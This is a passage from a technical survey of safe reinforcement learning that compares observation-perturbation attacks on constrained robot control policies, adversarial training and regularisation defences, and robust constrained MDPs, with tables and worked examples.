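The likely reason is the quality of the critics, which Liu and colleagues consider decisive. A policy that almost never breaks a rule gives its cost critic few violations to learn from, whereas reward arrives at every step. PPO also doesn't use critics of this kind, so Liu and colleagues had to train them specially for the attacks. When they attacked policies from SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO, two constrained methods that train with such critics, Maximum Cost produced the higher average cost in all ten comparisons.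 Against CVPO in Car-Circle, for instance, the average cost was 98 under Maximum Cost and 52 under Maximum Reward. Against FOCOPS, which like PPO learns only from its current policy's experience, Maximum Reward produced the higher cost in Car-Circle, and the two attacks produced nearly equal costs in Car-Run.

The drop in reward is further evidence that the critics were poor. With an exact critic, even a greedy Maximum Reward attack can't reduce the reward return. The attack can always report the true state, so the reading it chooses is at least as good as the true one in every state. By the policy improvement theorem, the return over the whole run is then at least as high as without the attack. But the attack cut the reward from 447 to 296 in Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 in Drone-Circle. Discounting might explain a small discrepancy, since the reported totals are not discounted, but hardly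 one this large. Either the critics or the search for the best reading must have been far off.

The Maximum Reward attack was stealthy in only four of the six tasks. In the other two, the theorem's condition did not hold and the attack reduced the reward, but it still caused constraint violations. The Maximum Cost attack was stealthy only in Car-Run, although it reduced the reward by less than 2% in Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Ant-Circle.

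A tester checking whether a policy is safe should therefore run both attacks and use the higher of the two costs. Mixing the two objectives brought no clear advantage. Liu and colleagues tried three weightings and found no trend.

### Attackers who know the safety rule

Both critic-based attacks require access to the policy's network and good critics, which an outsider would rarely have. *PNAct* (2025) describes an attacker with even more access, who plants a backdoor during training so that the agent behaves normally until the environment reaches certain states and then acts unsafely. More recent work on attacks after training assumes less access.

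Jiang and colleagues base their attack on the safety rule instead of a cost critic. The attacker has the rule, written in signal temporal logic, and searches for observations that make the agent violate it. The strongest version also has access to the policy and the dynamics, while the weakest has neither and trains substitutes for both. The table gives the share of runs with a violation at ε = 0.15, the largest perturbation budget, for two navigation tasks, a motor, and a bicycle model. The last column shows the best of three earlier attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning.

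| Task | Policy and dynamics known | Neither known | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 74.6% | 38.6% | 11.4% |
| CarCircle | 90.4% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| DC motor | 46.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| Bicycle | 46.2% | 28.8% | 23.0% |

Without an attack, all four policies violated the rule in less than 2% of runs. The attack was far stronger than earlier ones when the attacker had full knowledge, but when the attacker didn't know the policy or the dynamics, it outperformed them by a large margin only in PointGoal. This "black-box" attacker still knows the exact safety rule, can practise in the environment, and can read and change every sensor. The victim policies had learned to maximise the robustness value of the task, not to solve a CMDP, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for PPO-Lagrangian.

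*Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the safety rule. The attacker supplies the rule's general form, such as "always stay between two walls", and estimates the numbers in it from 100 recorded runs. In the PointCircle task, the walls are 1 metre either side of the centre, and the attacker's estimate was 1.0086 metres. The recordings have to include the cost signal, because the attacker uses it to discard unsafe runs. The attacker perturbs the observations only when the agent is unusually close to breaking the rule.

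With full access and ε = 0.2, this attack caused a violation in more than 90% of PointCircle runs. Without access to the policy or the dynamics, it scored 0.01 in that task on the paper's score of cost relative to budget, the same as random noise. The score was 0.50 when the attacker knew only the policy and 0.57 when it knew both, so most of the gain came from knowing the policy. The other two victims are poor evidence because, even without an attack, only 41% of runs in PointGoal and 72% in the swimming task were safe. Maximum Cost scored 0.00 at every budget in PointCircle and PointGoal, another sign that its strength varies greatly from one victim to the next.

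### Recorded safe behaviour as the only source

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* gives the attacker only 20 recorded runs of the victim operating normally and safely, and a separate environment in which to practise the same task. The attacker does not know the safety rule or the victim's policy. From the recordings and practice, it learns what the safe controller seems to avoid, how the robot moves, and a substitute for the controller's policy. It never sees a safety label and never queries the victim's policy to plan the attack, but it does read the robot's observations while the robot runs.

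The tests covered four Bullet tasks (Car-Circle, Car-Run, Drone-Circle and Drone-Run) and a map in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Each task had one victim policy, which was attacked at three budgets, with 50 episodes per condition. The budgets were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 for Car-Circle, Car-Run and Drone-Run, 0.01 to 0.05 for Drone-Circle, and 0.003 to 0.007 for MetaDrive. The Bullet victims were policies that Liu and colleagues had released. Their files are named "RobustPPOLagrangian", but these particular policies were trained without an adversary, so the main results are about undefended policies.

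The attack produced a higher cost than every baseline with the same access in 12 of the 15 conditions, though those baselines were only two kinds of random noise. In 7 of the 12, it also beat both Maximum Cost and Maximum Reward. At the largest budgets, the average cost rose from 1.14 to 125 in Car-Circle and from 0.10 to 257 in Car-Run, where a run lasted 300 steps. A more informative comparison is with attacks that simply push the robot away from its recorded behaviour. The full attack beat the best of these in 9 of the 12 Bullet conditions.

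The three failures were Car-Run at 0.05 and Drone-Run at 0.05 and 0.10, where random noise did more damage. In Car-Run at 0.05, the attack raised the cost only to 1.88, whereas Liu and colleagues' critic-based attacks had made the car speed for nearly the whole run with the same budget. Lack of access therefore weakens the attack considerably at small budgets. In a separate test on additional independently trained victims, the attack beat random noise in only 19 of 33 conditions when it used the victim's own recordings, but in 25 of 33 when it used recordings of a different safe controller for the same task. Keeping a controller's recordings secret would offer little protection if recordings of similar controllers are public.

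Reward was a poor sign of the attack in MetaDrive, where it stayed within 4% of normal while the cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93. The cost counts only the steps in which the car exceeds a speed limit of 10 km/h. Runs last up to 1,001 steps, so the car was speeding about 1% of the time. In Drone-Run, the reward rose from 829 to 964 as the attack budget increased, but it was 1,137 without an attack, so a monitor might have detected the drop.

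Total cost can also mislead. In Drone-Circle, as the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step nearly tripled, but the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Above a budget of 0.05, the total cost fell because the drone had less time to accumulate it. Early endings may also explain the low costs in Liu and colleagues' Drone-Circle results, where the critic-based attacks cut the reward by about four fifths.

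A physical test used a small wheeled robot on an indoor track, with a PPO-Lagrangian policy trained on the robot itself. At ε = 0.1, the attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot never left the track in 20 runs without an attack or in 5 with random noise. Two versions of MAD that also used the attacker's substitute policy succeeded in 10 of 25 runs combined. An attack with the same objective but access to the real policy succeeded in 5 of 5 runs. An attack that used the victim's cost critic succeeded in only 3 of 10, because the critic's output barely changed within the budget and following its gradient mostly reduced the throttle.

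The robot's policy receives 128 numbers that a neural network extracts from the camera image, plus the speed and turning rate, and the attack changed these inputs. The test therefore represents an intruder in the robot's software, and is no evidence that someone could do the same by placing an object in front of the camera. It involved a single robot, policy and track. The experimenters ran the conditions in blocks over two days instead of alternating them, so comparisons within a session are more reliable than the pooled totals. The same research group developed this attack and the two based on temporal logic, so their results don't independently confirm one another.

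## Training policies to stay safe under false observations

The policies in the previous section were trained without false observations. Liu and colleagues also trained policies while their own attackers falsified the observations. They compared this adversarial training with a method adapted from ordinary reinforcement learning, which penalises a policy for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. Adversarial training kept the cost under attack far lower, although often still above the limit. In 2026, another group attacked some of the same policies with larger perturbations and found the opposite ranking.

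### The robust objective

With π∘ν again standing for the behaviour of a policy π under an adversary ν, the robust version of the constrained problem is to

maximise V_r(π∘ν) subject to V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ for every allowed ν.

A policy that meets this constraint is robustly feasible. Reporting the true state is an allowed ν, so such a policy also stays within the limit when its readings are accurate. Car-Run has a robustly feasible policy at any perturbation budget, because a car that ignores its readings and stands still incurs no cost.

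The formula doesn't specify which adversary applies to the reward. If attacks are rare, a designer may care mostly about the reward when there is no attack. A more cautious designer might maximise the lowest reward that any adversary can cause. During training, Liu and colleagues measure the reward and cost returns under the same adversary, which tries to raise one or the other.

### One round of adversarial training

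In Car-Run, each round begins with 40,000 steps of driving, or 200 runs. At every step, the attacker searches for a harmful reading within the current budget. The policy acts on that reading, and the simulator moves the car from its true position. The usual PPO-Lagrangian update then adjusts the policy and the multiplier λ, with the false readings as the policy's input and both returns measured under attack. Training therefore penalizes driving that is safe only with accurate readings.

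Next, the program refits the critics, the networks that the attacker uses to estimate future cost and reward. It fits the cost critic Q_c(s,a) to the target

c + γQ̄_c(s′,a′),

where Q̄_c is a slowly updated copy of the critic and a′ is an action that the policy would take in the next state s′. It fits the reward critic in the same way.

The program then raises the perturbation budget slightly, up to the full ε of 0.05. The next round starts with an attacker based on the new critics. Liu and colleagues increase the budget gradually because a strong attacker in the first rounds could keep the policy from exploring. Training on Car-Run took 100 rounds. The time to train a single agent ranged from four hours for Car-Run to seven days for Ant-Circle.

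### What the contraction proof covers

To improve a policy, the program has to know how well it performs under attack. Liu and colleagues prove that repeated estimation converges to the right answer. Their operator takes any guess V at the cost return from each state and replaces it with

(TV)(s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) [c(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

If two guesses of the cost return differ by at most d in every state, then after one application of the operator they differ by at most γd. The operator is therefore a contraction, and applying it repeatedly to any starting guess converges to the true cost return. At γ = 0.995, a thousand applications shrink the initial error to less than 1% of its size. The same holds for the reward return.

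This is the standard result for evaluating a policy, because with π and ν both fixed, π∘ν is itself a policy. A second operator replaces the fixed ν(s) with the worst reading in the ball. It is also a contraction, so in a small finite problem one can compute the exact worst case for a given policy. Zhang and colleagues had proved the same for reward in 2020.

In adversarial training, however, the policy changes every round and the attacker changes with it. Neither result shows that this process converges, or that it ends at a robustly feasible policy. The proofs also assume exact state values, but the critics are neural networks that estimate those values from samples.

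### Whether one attacker can stand in for all

Liu and colleagues claim that a policy whose cost stays within the limit under the Maximum Cost attack is safe under every allowed perturbation. For the exact worst attacker this is true by definition. If ν_MC maximises V_c(π∘ν), then

V_c(π∘ν) ≤ V_c(π∘ν_MC) ≤ κ for every allowed ν.

The attacker in the experiments is weaker because it chooses each false reading greedily, as if no more would follow. The proof in the appendix assumes that this greedy rule produces the exact worst attacker, but it may not. Suppose a car is 30 centimetres from a wall and one false reading moves it 10 centimetres closer. If later readings were accurate, the car would steer back in time, so every action has an expected cost of zero and the greedy attacker has no reason to prefer the harmful reading. An attacker that planned ahead would repeat that reading until the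 car crashed. Errors in the critics and an incomplete search for the most harmful reading weaken the attack further.

The experiments contain direct counterexamples. The table gives the average cost of the policies trained against the Maximum Cost attack, over five training seeds with 50 episodes each. The cost limit is again 5, and MAD is the attack that changes the policy's action as much as possible.

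| Task | Maximum Cost | Maximum Reward | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Drone-Run | 3.00 | 13.48 | 0.00 |
| Ant-Run | 2.21 | 5.30 | 0.00 |
| Car-Circle | 1.44 | 8.99 | 4.40 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.88 | 11.16 | 7.64 |
| Ant-Circle | 1.90 | 9.00 | 1.58 |

All six averages are within the limit under the Maximum Cost attack, but five exceed it under the Maximum Reward attack. This would be impossible if the Maximum Cost attacker actually maximized cost. The excess is small in Ant-Run, but the other four are too large to dismiss.

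The corresponding claim for Maximum Reward is weaker even in theory. If a policy's cost stays within the limit when the exact Maximum Reward attacker raises its reward as far as possible, the attacked behaviour is feasible and so earns no more than the optimal safe policy. Any other perturbation yields at most the same reward, so this rules out tempting behaviour but not unsafe behaviour. For example, a slow car that drifts over the boundary earns little reward but still violates the constraint.

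### Why the best policy may need randomness or memory

The networks in these experiments choose actions from the current observation alone. A three-state example in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues quantifies the limits of such policies. The states S₁, S₂ and S₃ form a cycle, and the agent can stay or move to the next state. It earns 1 for leaving S₁ or for staying in S₂ or S₃, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. The adversary can report any state as any other.

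The table gives the return from each starting state under the worst adversary. The last row is an additional calculation for the same example.

| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

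The optimal policy for accurate readings moves in S₁ and stays elsewhere. The adversary can make the agent take the wrong action every time by reporting S₂ when the agent is in S₁, and S₁ when it is anywhere else. These false reports don't affect a policy with the same action probabilities in every state. Choosing between moving and staying by coin toss guarantees a return of 50 from all three states, which no deterministic policy does. No memoryless policy is best from every state, because always staying is unbeatable from S₂ and S₃ but earns nothing from S₁.

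Memory helps further if the agent knows where it starts. An agent that starts in S₁ can move once and then stay forever, which earns 100 whatever the adversary reports. It only has to remember whether it has already moved. A memoryless policy can guarantee at most about 60.7 from S₁, because the adversary can report the same state at every step, which leaves the policy with one fixed probability of staying.

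The robust objective of Liu and colleagues averages over starting states, so if a finite problem has any robustly feasible memoryless policy, it has one that is best among such policies. But a policy with memory may do better, and improving a policy state by state, as in an ordinary MDP, may not find the best memoryless one.

Making a policy more random does not by itself protect it from attack. Liu and colleagues trained SAC-Lagrangian policies without an adversary and varied how strongly training rewarded random behaviour. Under the Maximum Cost attack, the strongest setting had the highest cost in both tasks, at 113 in Car-Circle and 168 in Car-Run, compared with 84 and 42 for the weakest. Liu and colleagues left robust training for off-policy methods like this one, which learn from stored experience, to future work.

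### Penalising changes in the action

State-adversarial regularisation, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the training runs undisturbed and adds a penalty to the loss. It rests on a bound on lost reward that resembles the earlier bounds on added cost. From any starting state, the worst adversary lowers the reward return by at most

2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] × R_max × max D_TV[π(·|ŝ), π(·|s)].

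R_max is the largest absolute reward of a single step, and the last factor is the largest change in the action probabilities over all states s and allowed readings ŝ. At γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if that change is below about 1%, so it is mainly a reason to keep the change small.

Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, so the method penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives an upper bound on it. For each state the policy visits, the program searches the ball for the reading that changes the action distribution most, then adjusts the policy to reduce that change. The MAD attack searches for the same reading. An ordinary gradient search can't start from the true state, because the divergence is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or calculate an upper bound on the divergence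 over the whole ball.

Liu and colleagues added this penalty to PPO-Lagrangian. The car still gathers its experience with accurate readings, so λ adjusts only to the cost incurred without an attack. The penalty is the same for a change towards the wall as for an equally large change away from it, and training never measures whether the change leads to a violation.

### Costs under attack

Under the Maximum Cost attack, regularised policies had an average cost of 13.77 in Car-Run and 126.3 in Car-Circle, while policies trained against that attack had costs of about 0 and 1.44. The next table uses a stricter measure, the highest average cost from any of the five attacks in the previous section. Training and testing used the same ε.

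| Task | Undefended | Random noise in training | Regularised | Trained against Maximum Cost | Trained against Maximum Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.08 | 183.88 | 13.77 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 79.00 | 33.31 | 56.94 | 13.48 | 6.62 |
| Ant-Run | 120.68 | 80.96 | 122.69 | 5.30 | 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | 89.23 | 103.52 | 126.30 | 8.99 | 2.21 |
| Drone-Circle | 42.04 | 32.79 | 72.83 | 11.16 | 12.33 |
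| Ant-Circle | 80.59 | 54.54 | 82.24 | 9.00 | 5.72 |

Adversarial training reduced the highest cost in every task, usually by a factor of ten or more. Training against Maximum Reward kept this cost within the limit in three tasks, while training against Maximum Cost did so in only one. This is the opposite of what the theory suggests, and poor cost critics may again be the reason. Regularisation helped in Car-Run and Drone-Run, made little difference in the two Ant tasks, and was worse than no defence in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle.

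Liu and colleagues also replaced the MAD reading in the penalty with the reading from one of their own attacks. In Car-Run, the Maximum Cost version kept the highest cost to 3.28. But in four of the twelve combinations of task and attack, the policy learned so little that it earned less than 30% of the undefended policy's reward. Three of these four policies had zero cost because they barely did anything. Liu and colleagues say the failures occur because their attacks select readings that lead to high reward, while the penalty forces the policy to act on those readings as it would in the original, less rewarding state.

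Adversarial training also worked with FOCOPS, another constrained method. In Car-Circle, it reduced the cost under the Maximum Reward attack from 48.9 to below 1. In Car-Run, it reduced all costs under the two critic-based attacks from at least 25 to below 1.

The rewards in Car-Run suggest why the two methods differ. There the reward is the distance covered, so it also measures average speed.

| Training | Reward without an attack | Reward under Maximum Cost | Cost under Maximum Cost |
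|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 561 | 625 | 184.04 |
| Regularised | 534 | 567 | 13.77 |
| Against Maximum Cost | 506 | 553 | 0.00 |

When not under attack, the undefended car drives just below the speed limit. The attack speeds up the regularised car about half as much as it speeds up the undefended car, but still pushes it over the limit. The adversarially trained car speeds up more than the regularised one, but stays below the limit because it normally drives more slowly. Even under attack, it doesn't quite reach the undefended car's normal speed. In this task, regularisation made the policy less sensitive to the attack, while adversarial training mainly gave it a larger safety margin.

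Earlier results for reward alone had suggested the opposite. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a simulated hopper in half of its training steps, its reward without an attack fell from 3168 to 174. The regularised hopper earned 3523 without an attack and 1403 under the strongest attack, compared with 733 for the undefended one under attack. The adversary used in training may partly explain the poor result. PPO has no critic for individual actions, so the attacker chose the reading with the lowest estimated state value rather than the one that led to the worst action. Liu and colleagues trained separate critics and gradually increased the attack budget, but they didn't test which change mattered.

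### A second test of the same policies

Liu and colleagues released defended policies, which made a later test possible. The defence study in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* ran the paper's attack, which learns from recorded safe runs, against one policy for each task and training method. The table gives the average cost over 50 episodes at ε = 0.10.

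| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Against Maximum Reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Against Maximum Cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Regularised, MAD | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularised, Maximum Cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularised, Maximum Reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

Regularisation reduced the cost in every task, but adversarial training helped in only some. The missing entry is for a policy that earned almost no reward even without an attack.

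In Drone-Run, adversarial training appears to have made policies more fragile, but the cost reported for the undefended drone is below its worst case. In a separate 20-episode test at the same budget, uniform random noise alone gave that drone a cost of 128.8. The policy trained against Maximum Cost may therefore be no more fragile than the undefended one. The policies trained on noise or against Maximum Reward still had costs much higher than 128.8.

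The same study tested whether corrupting the recordings from which the attacker learns would protect the undefended controllers. It added noise to the observations or actions, or replaced up to half of the runs with random behaviour. In Drone-Circle, the cost under attack fell in 14 of 15 conditions. In Car-Circle, it ranged from 0.71 to 1.25 times its value with clean recordings, and in Drone-Run it rose to as much as 25 times that value. Corruption also made the recordings much less useful for legitimate use. A policy that imitated the clean Drone-Circle runs earned a reward of 740, while policies that imitated the corrupted runs earned at most 387.

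### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies' results for adversarially trained policies don't conflict, because a policy can be safe under small perturbations and fail under larger ones. Liu and colleagues trained and tested with ε = 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone, so the later attack used twice the budget on the car and four times the budget on the drone. In Car-Circle, the average cost of the policy trained against the Maximum Cost attack rose from at most 9 at the training budget to 65 at double that budget. This is expected if the policy's protection comes mainly from a safety margin, because training makes the margin only as large as the attacks require. The later study also ran its attack at 0.05, which would be the fairest comparison for the car, but its table of costs for defended policies covers only 0.10.

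The results for regularised policies are harder to reconcile. In Car-Circle, the policies regularised with Maximum Cost readings had an average cost of 91 under that attack at ε = 0.05, yet the later attack produced a cost of only 0.8 at ε = 0.10. The highest possible cost can't fall as the budget grows, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Unless the released policy was far better than the average of its five seeds, the later attack missed perturbations that would have produced about a hundred times the cost. When the attacker could use the victim's real gradients instead of those of a substitute policy, the cost rose to 7.5, above the limit of 5. The same reversal occurs in Drone-Circle, where the cost was 55 at the smaller budget and 10 at the larger one.

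The attackers' different knowledge of the victim probably explains most of this difference. Liu and colleagues' attacker had critics for the victim itself, while the later one had to guess how the victim would react. A smooth policy reacts less to each reading, so a wrong guess may do little. Regularisation may therefore be a useful defence against an outsider who has only recordings, but it is weak evidence of safety against someone with access to the controller. Even for the outsider, the figures are not upper limits. For three of the nine adversarially trained victims, attacks based on recordings of the undefended policies were stronger at every budget than attacks based on the victims' own recordings.

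Training with random noise, by contrast, gave little protection against targeted attacks in either study. A slower policy sometimes did better without any robust training. In the later study, undefended Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS drove more slowly than the usual victim and had zero cost up to ε = 0.10. At ε = 0.20, their cost rose to between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the usual victim.

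Yan and Sun (2024), in *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV*, applied the same seven training methods to a simulated Toyota hybrid. The policy sets the engine power from two readings, the speed and the battery's charge. Its reward is the negative of the fuel it uses, and its cost measures how far the charge goes outside an allowed range. They set the cost budget to 0.015 and used four training seeds.

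Policies trained against the Maximum Cost attack had an average cost of 3.25 under it, compared with 33.82 for regularised policies. Most of this gap does not come from false readings, so it is not strong support for adversarial training. The regularised policies already had a cost of 30.14 without an attack, and the attack added just 3.68. They used about 3% less fuel than undefended policies, whose cost without an attack was only 3.83. Under the same attack, undefended policies had a cost of 5.27, and policies trained on random noise had 2.52, slightly less than the adversarially trained ones. With only two readings and a small budget, the attack could do little harm. The Maximum Reward attack produced a higher average cost than Maximum Cost for all seven methods, including the one trained specifically against Maximum Cost.

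## Constraints that must hold for every plausible model of the environment

The training methods in the previous section prepare a car for false readings on an unchanging road. If the road or tyres may change instead, the designer can require the policy to keep its cost return within the limit under every transition model in an uncertainty set.

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, and Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, added this requirement to the constrained MDP. The result is the robust constrained MDP, or RCMDP:

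maximise over π: the minimum over p in 𝒫 of V_r(π, p)

subject to: the maximum over p in 𝒫 of V_c(π, p) ≤ κ

Here 𝒫 is the uncertainty set, and V_r(π, p) and V_c(π, p) are the reward and cost returns of policy π when the environment follows model p. The solution is the robustly feasible policy with the highest guaranteed reward. The constraint limits only the average cost over runs, so even this policy may occasionally crash. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the unconstrained theory, describes 𝒫 as the set of transition probabilities that are plausible given the available data, such as all those within some distance of an estimate.

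### Common uncertainty sets

Most uncertainty sets are built around a nominal model p̂, which comes from a simulator or from data. For each state and action, p̂ gives a probability distribution over next states, and the set contains every distribution close enough to it. The distance measure determines which distributions the adversary can choose.

A contamination set contains all mixtures (1−η)p̂ + ηq, where q can be any distribution. In effect, the adversary decides where the car goes next with probability η. A total variation set lets the adversary move up to β of probability from some next states to others. A norm ball limits the size of p − p̂. With the L₁ norm, it is equivalent to a total variation set, because the L₁ distance is twice the total variation distance. An optimal-transport set limits the amount of probability moved, weighted by the distance it moves, so a jump across the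 road uses up more of the limit than a small push.

For example, suppose there are only two states, one safe and one dangerous, with future costs of 0 and 10. An action leads to the safe state with probability 0.95 and to the dangerous one with probability 0.05. The table gives the worst case under each set. The optimal-transport rows allow an average shift of 2 centimetres.

| Uncertainty set | Probability of the dangerous state | Expected future cost |
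|---|---|---|
| None (nominal model) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Contamination, η = 0.1 | 0.145 | 1.45 |
| Total variation, β = 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| L₁ ball, radius 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| L₂ ball, radius 0.1 | 0.121 | 1.21 |
| Optimal transport, states 1 metre apart | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Optimal transport, states 10 centimetres apart | 0.25 | 2.50 |

Under contamination the cost is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45. The total variation adversary raises the cost slightly more because it takes the whole 0.1 from the safe state, while contamination takes a tenth of the probability of every state, including the dangerous one. A radius of 0.1 means something different for each set, so radii from papers that use different sets are not directly comparable.

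Contamination and total variation both ignore distance, and let the adversary move a car from the middle of the road straight into a wall. For contamination, the worst-case future cost is always

(1−η) × the nominal expectation + η × the highest future cost of any state.

The second term is the same for every state and action, so it does not favor policies that keep the car away from the wall. If the worst state is a wreck whose future cost no policy can change, contamination only adds a constant and reduces the discount factor from γ to γ(1−η), which gives later costs less weight. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.1 and a wreck that costs 1 per step forever, the constant is about 91, so no policy could meet a cost limit of 5.

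A different drawback of sets that use the Kullback–Leibler divergence is that they normally exclude any outcome that is impossible in the nominal model. If the simulated car never skids in the nominal model, it never skids in any model in the set. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) points out that optimal transport doesn't have this restriction, so it also suits simulators with deterministic physics.

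### Rectangularity and the worst-case cost

The adversary's best choice in one state could depend on its choices in all the others. Most researchers avoid this by assuming that the set of plausible models is rectangular. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the adversary picks a distribution from a set 𝒫(s,a) for each state and action, and no choice restricts another. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the more general s-rectangularity, under which the adversary picks separately for each state but jointly for all the actions in it. For example, if a car meets an unknown crosswind at a bend, (s,a)-rectangularity lets the wind depend on how the car steers, while s-rectangularity can require the wind to be the same for every action.

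With (s,a)-rectangularity, the worst-case cost return of a fixed policy satisfies a robust Bellman equation:

V_c(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [c(s,a) + γ max over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ_s′ p(s′)V_c(s′)]

The maximum is the calculation from the table, repeated for every state and action. Like the operator for the worst false reading in the previous section, this operator is a contraction, so applying it repeatedly converges to the exact worst case. The reward return satisfies the same equation with a minimum instead of the maximum.

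*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) notes that the worst model for a fixed policy is the same at every time step, so an adversary gains nothing by switching models during the run. The shape of the uncertainty set affects the amount of computation. For problems without a constraint, *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) proves efficient bounds for the L₁ and L∞ norms and hardness results for other integer norms.

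Rectangularity can make a policy look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a car takes two bends in a steady crosswind of unknown direction. Wind from the left gives it a 10% chance of leaving the road at the first bend and none at the second, and wind from the right does the reverse. If each departure costs 1, the expected cost is 0.1 in either wind. A rectangular adversary can reverse the wind between the bends and raise the expected cost to 0.2. If the limit is 0.15, the designer would reject a policy that is safe in both possible winds. Rectangularity can only overestimate the worst-case cost, so a policy that passes the rectangular test is safe in every model the designer had in mind.

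### A two-state example

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. Its two states can be thought of as a machine at work (s₀) and a maintenance stop (s₁). The machine starts at work, and action a₀ keeps it there. Action a₁ requests maintenance, but the request fails with probability p. After a stop, the machine always returns to work. Each step at work earns a reward of 1, and each maintenance step adds 1 to a separate total, which must be at least ρ after discounting. The designer knows only that p lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

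Let x be the probability that the policy chooses a₁ at work, and let m = x(1−p) be the resulting probability of a stop. With γ = 0.5, the two returns are

reward = 4/(2+m) and maintenance = 2m/(2+m).

Maintenance time and working time always add up to 2, so requiring at least ρ of maintenance is the same as limiting work to 2 − ρ. The problem therefore fits the definition of an RCMDP with a cost of 1 per working step and κ = 2 − ρ.

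Ma and colleagues set ρ = 1 in their numerical illustration, but no policy can satisfy that requirement. Even a policy that always requests maintenance reaches only 2/9 when p = 0.75. Policies can meet ρ = 0.1 if m is at least 2/19. A designer who assumes p = 0.5 chooses the smallest sufficient x, which is 4/19, but meeting the requirement for every p takes x = 8/19.

| Policy | Return | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 |
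|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, x = 4/19 | Reward | 1.854 | 1.900 | 1.949 |
| | Maintenance | 0.146 | 0.100 | 0.051 |
| Robust, x = 8/19 | Reward | 1.727 | 1.810 | 1.900 |
| | Maintenance | 0.273 | 0.190 | 0.100 |

The nominal policy does exactly the maintenance required at p = 0.5, so it violates the constraint at any higher p. At p = 0.75, it does only about half the required amount. The robust policy requests maintenance twice as often, which lowers the reward at p = 0.5 from 1.90 to 1.81.

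The reward and the constraint have different worst-case models. Reward is lowest at p = 0.25, where most requests succeed and the machine spends the most time away from work, while maintenance is lowest at p = 0.75, where most requests fail. The RCMDP therefore assigns the robust policy a reward of 1.727 and a maintenance return of 0.100, although no single value of p produces both. In an ordinary CMDP, reward minus λ times cost is the return of a single combined reward. This does not hold in the RCMDP, which is one reason the Lagrangian dual can miss the true optimum.

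### Which returns to protect

Mankowitz and colleagues compare two versions of the problem. The "robust constraint" version maximises reward in the nominal model and applies the worst case only to the cost. The "robust return, robust constraint" version (R3C) applies the worst case to both reward and cost, and is the RCMDP defined above. In the two-state example, both versions give x = 8/19, because more frequent maintenance lowers the reward whatever p is. They can differ when several policies are safe. For example, one of two safe routes may be quicker than the other on a dry road but slower on ice, while the other takes the same time on either. If the nominal road is dry, the first route is optimal under the robust-constraint version and the second is optimal under R3C. Mankowitz and colleagues recommend the robust-constraint version when changes in the environment are likely to affect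 safety much more than reward.

During R3C training, the agent acts in the nominal simulator. At every step, the program also computes where the same action would have led under three altered settings, such as three pole lengths for a robot that balances a pole. The reward critic then learns from the lowest estimated future reward among these outcomes, and the cost critic from the highest estimated future cost. The program picks the worst setting separately at each step, as rectangularity allows, so the pole can in effect change length mid-swing.

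They tested the policies on six simulated tasks, each with nine or ten settings not used in training, and five seeds. The table gives averages for policies trained with D4PG, a standard algorithm for continuous control. Overshoot is how far the average cost in an episode exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't.

| Training | Return | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint, not robust | 673 | 0.18 |
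| Robust reward, ordinary constraint | 708 | 0.17 |
| Robust constraint only | 684 | 0.11 |
| R3C | 734 | 0.10 |

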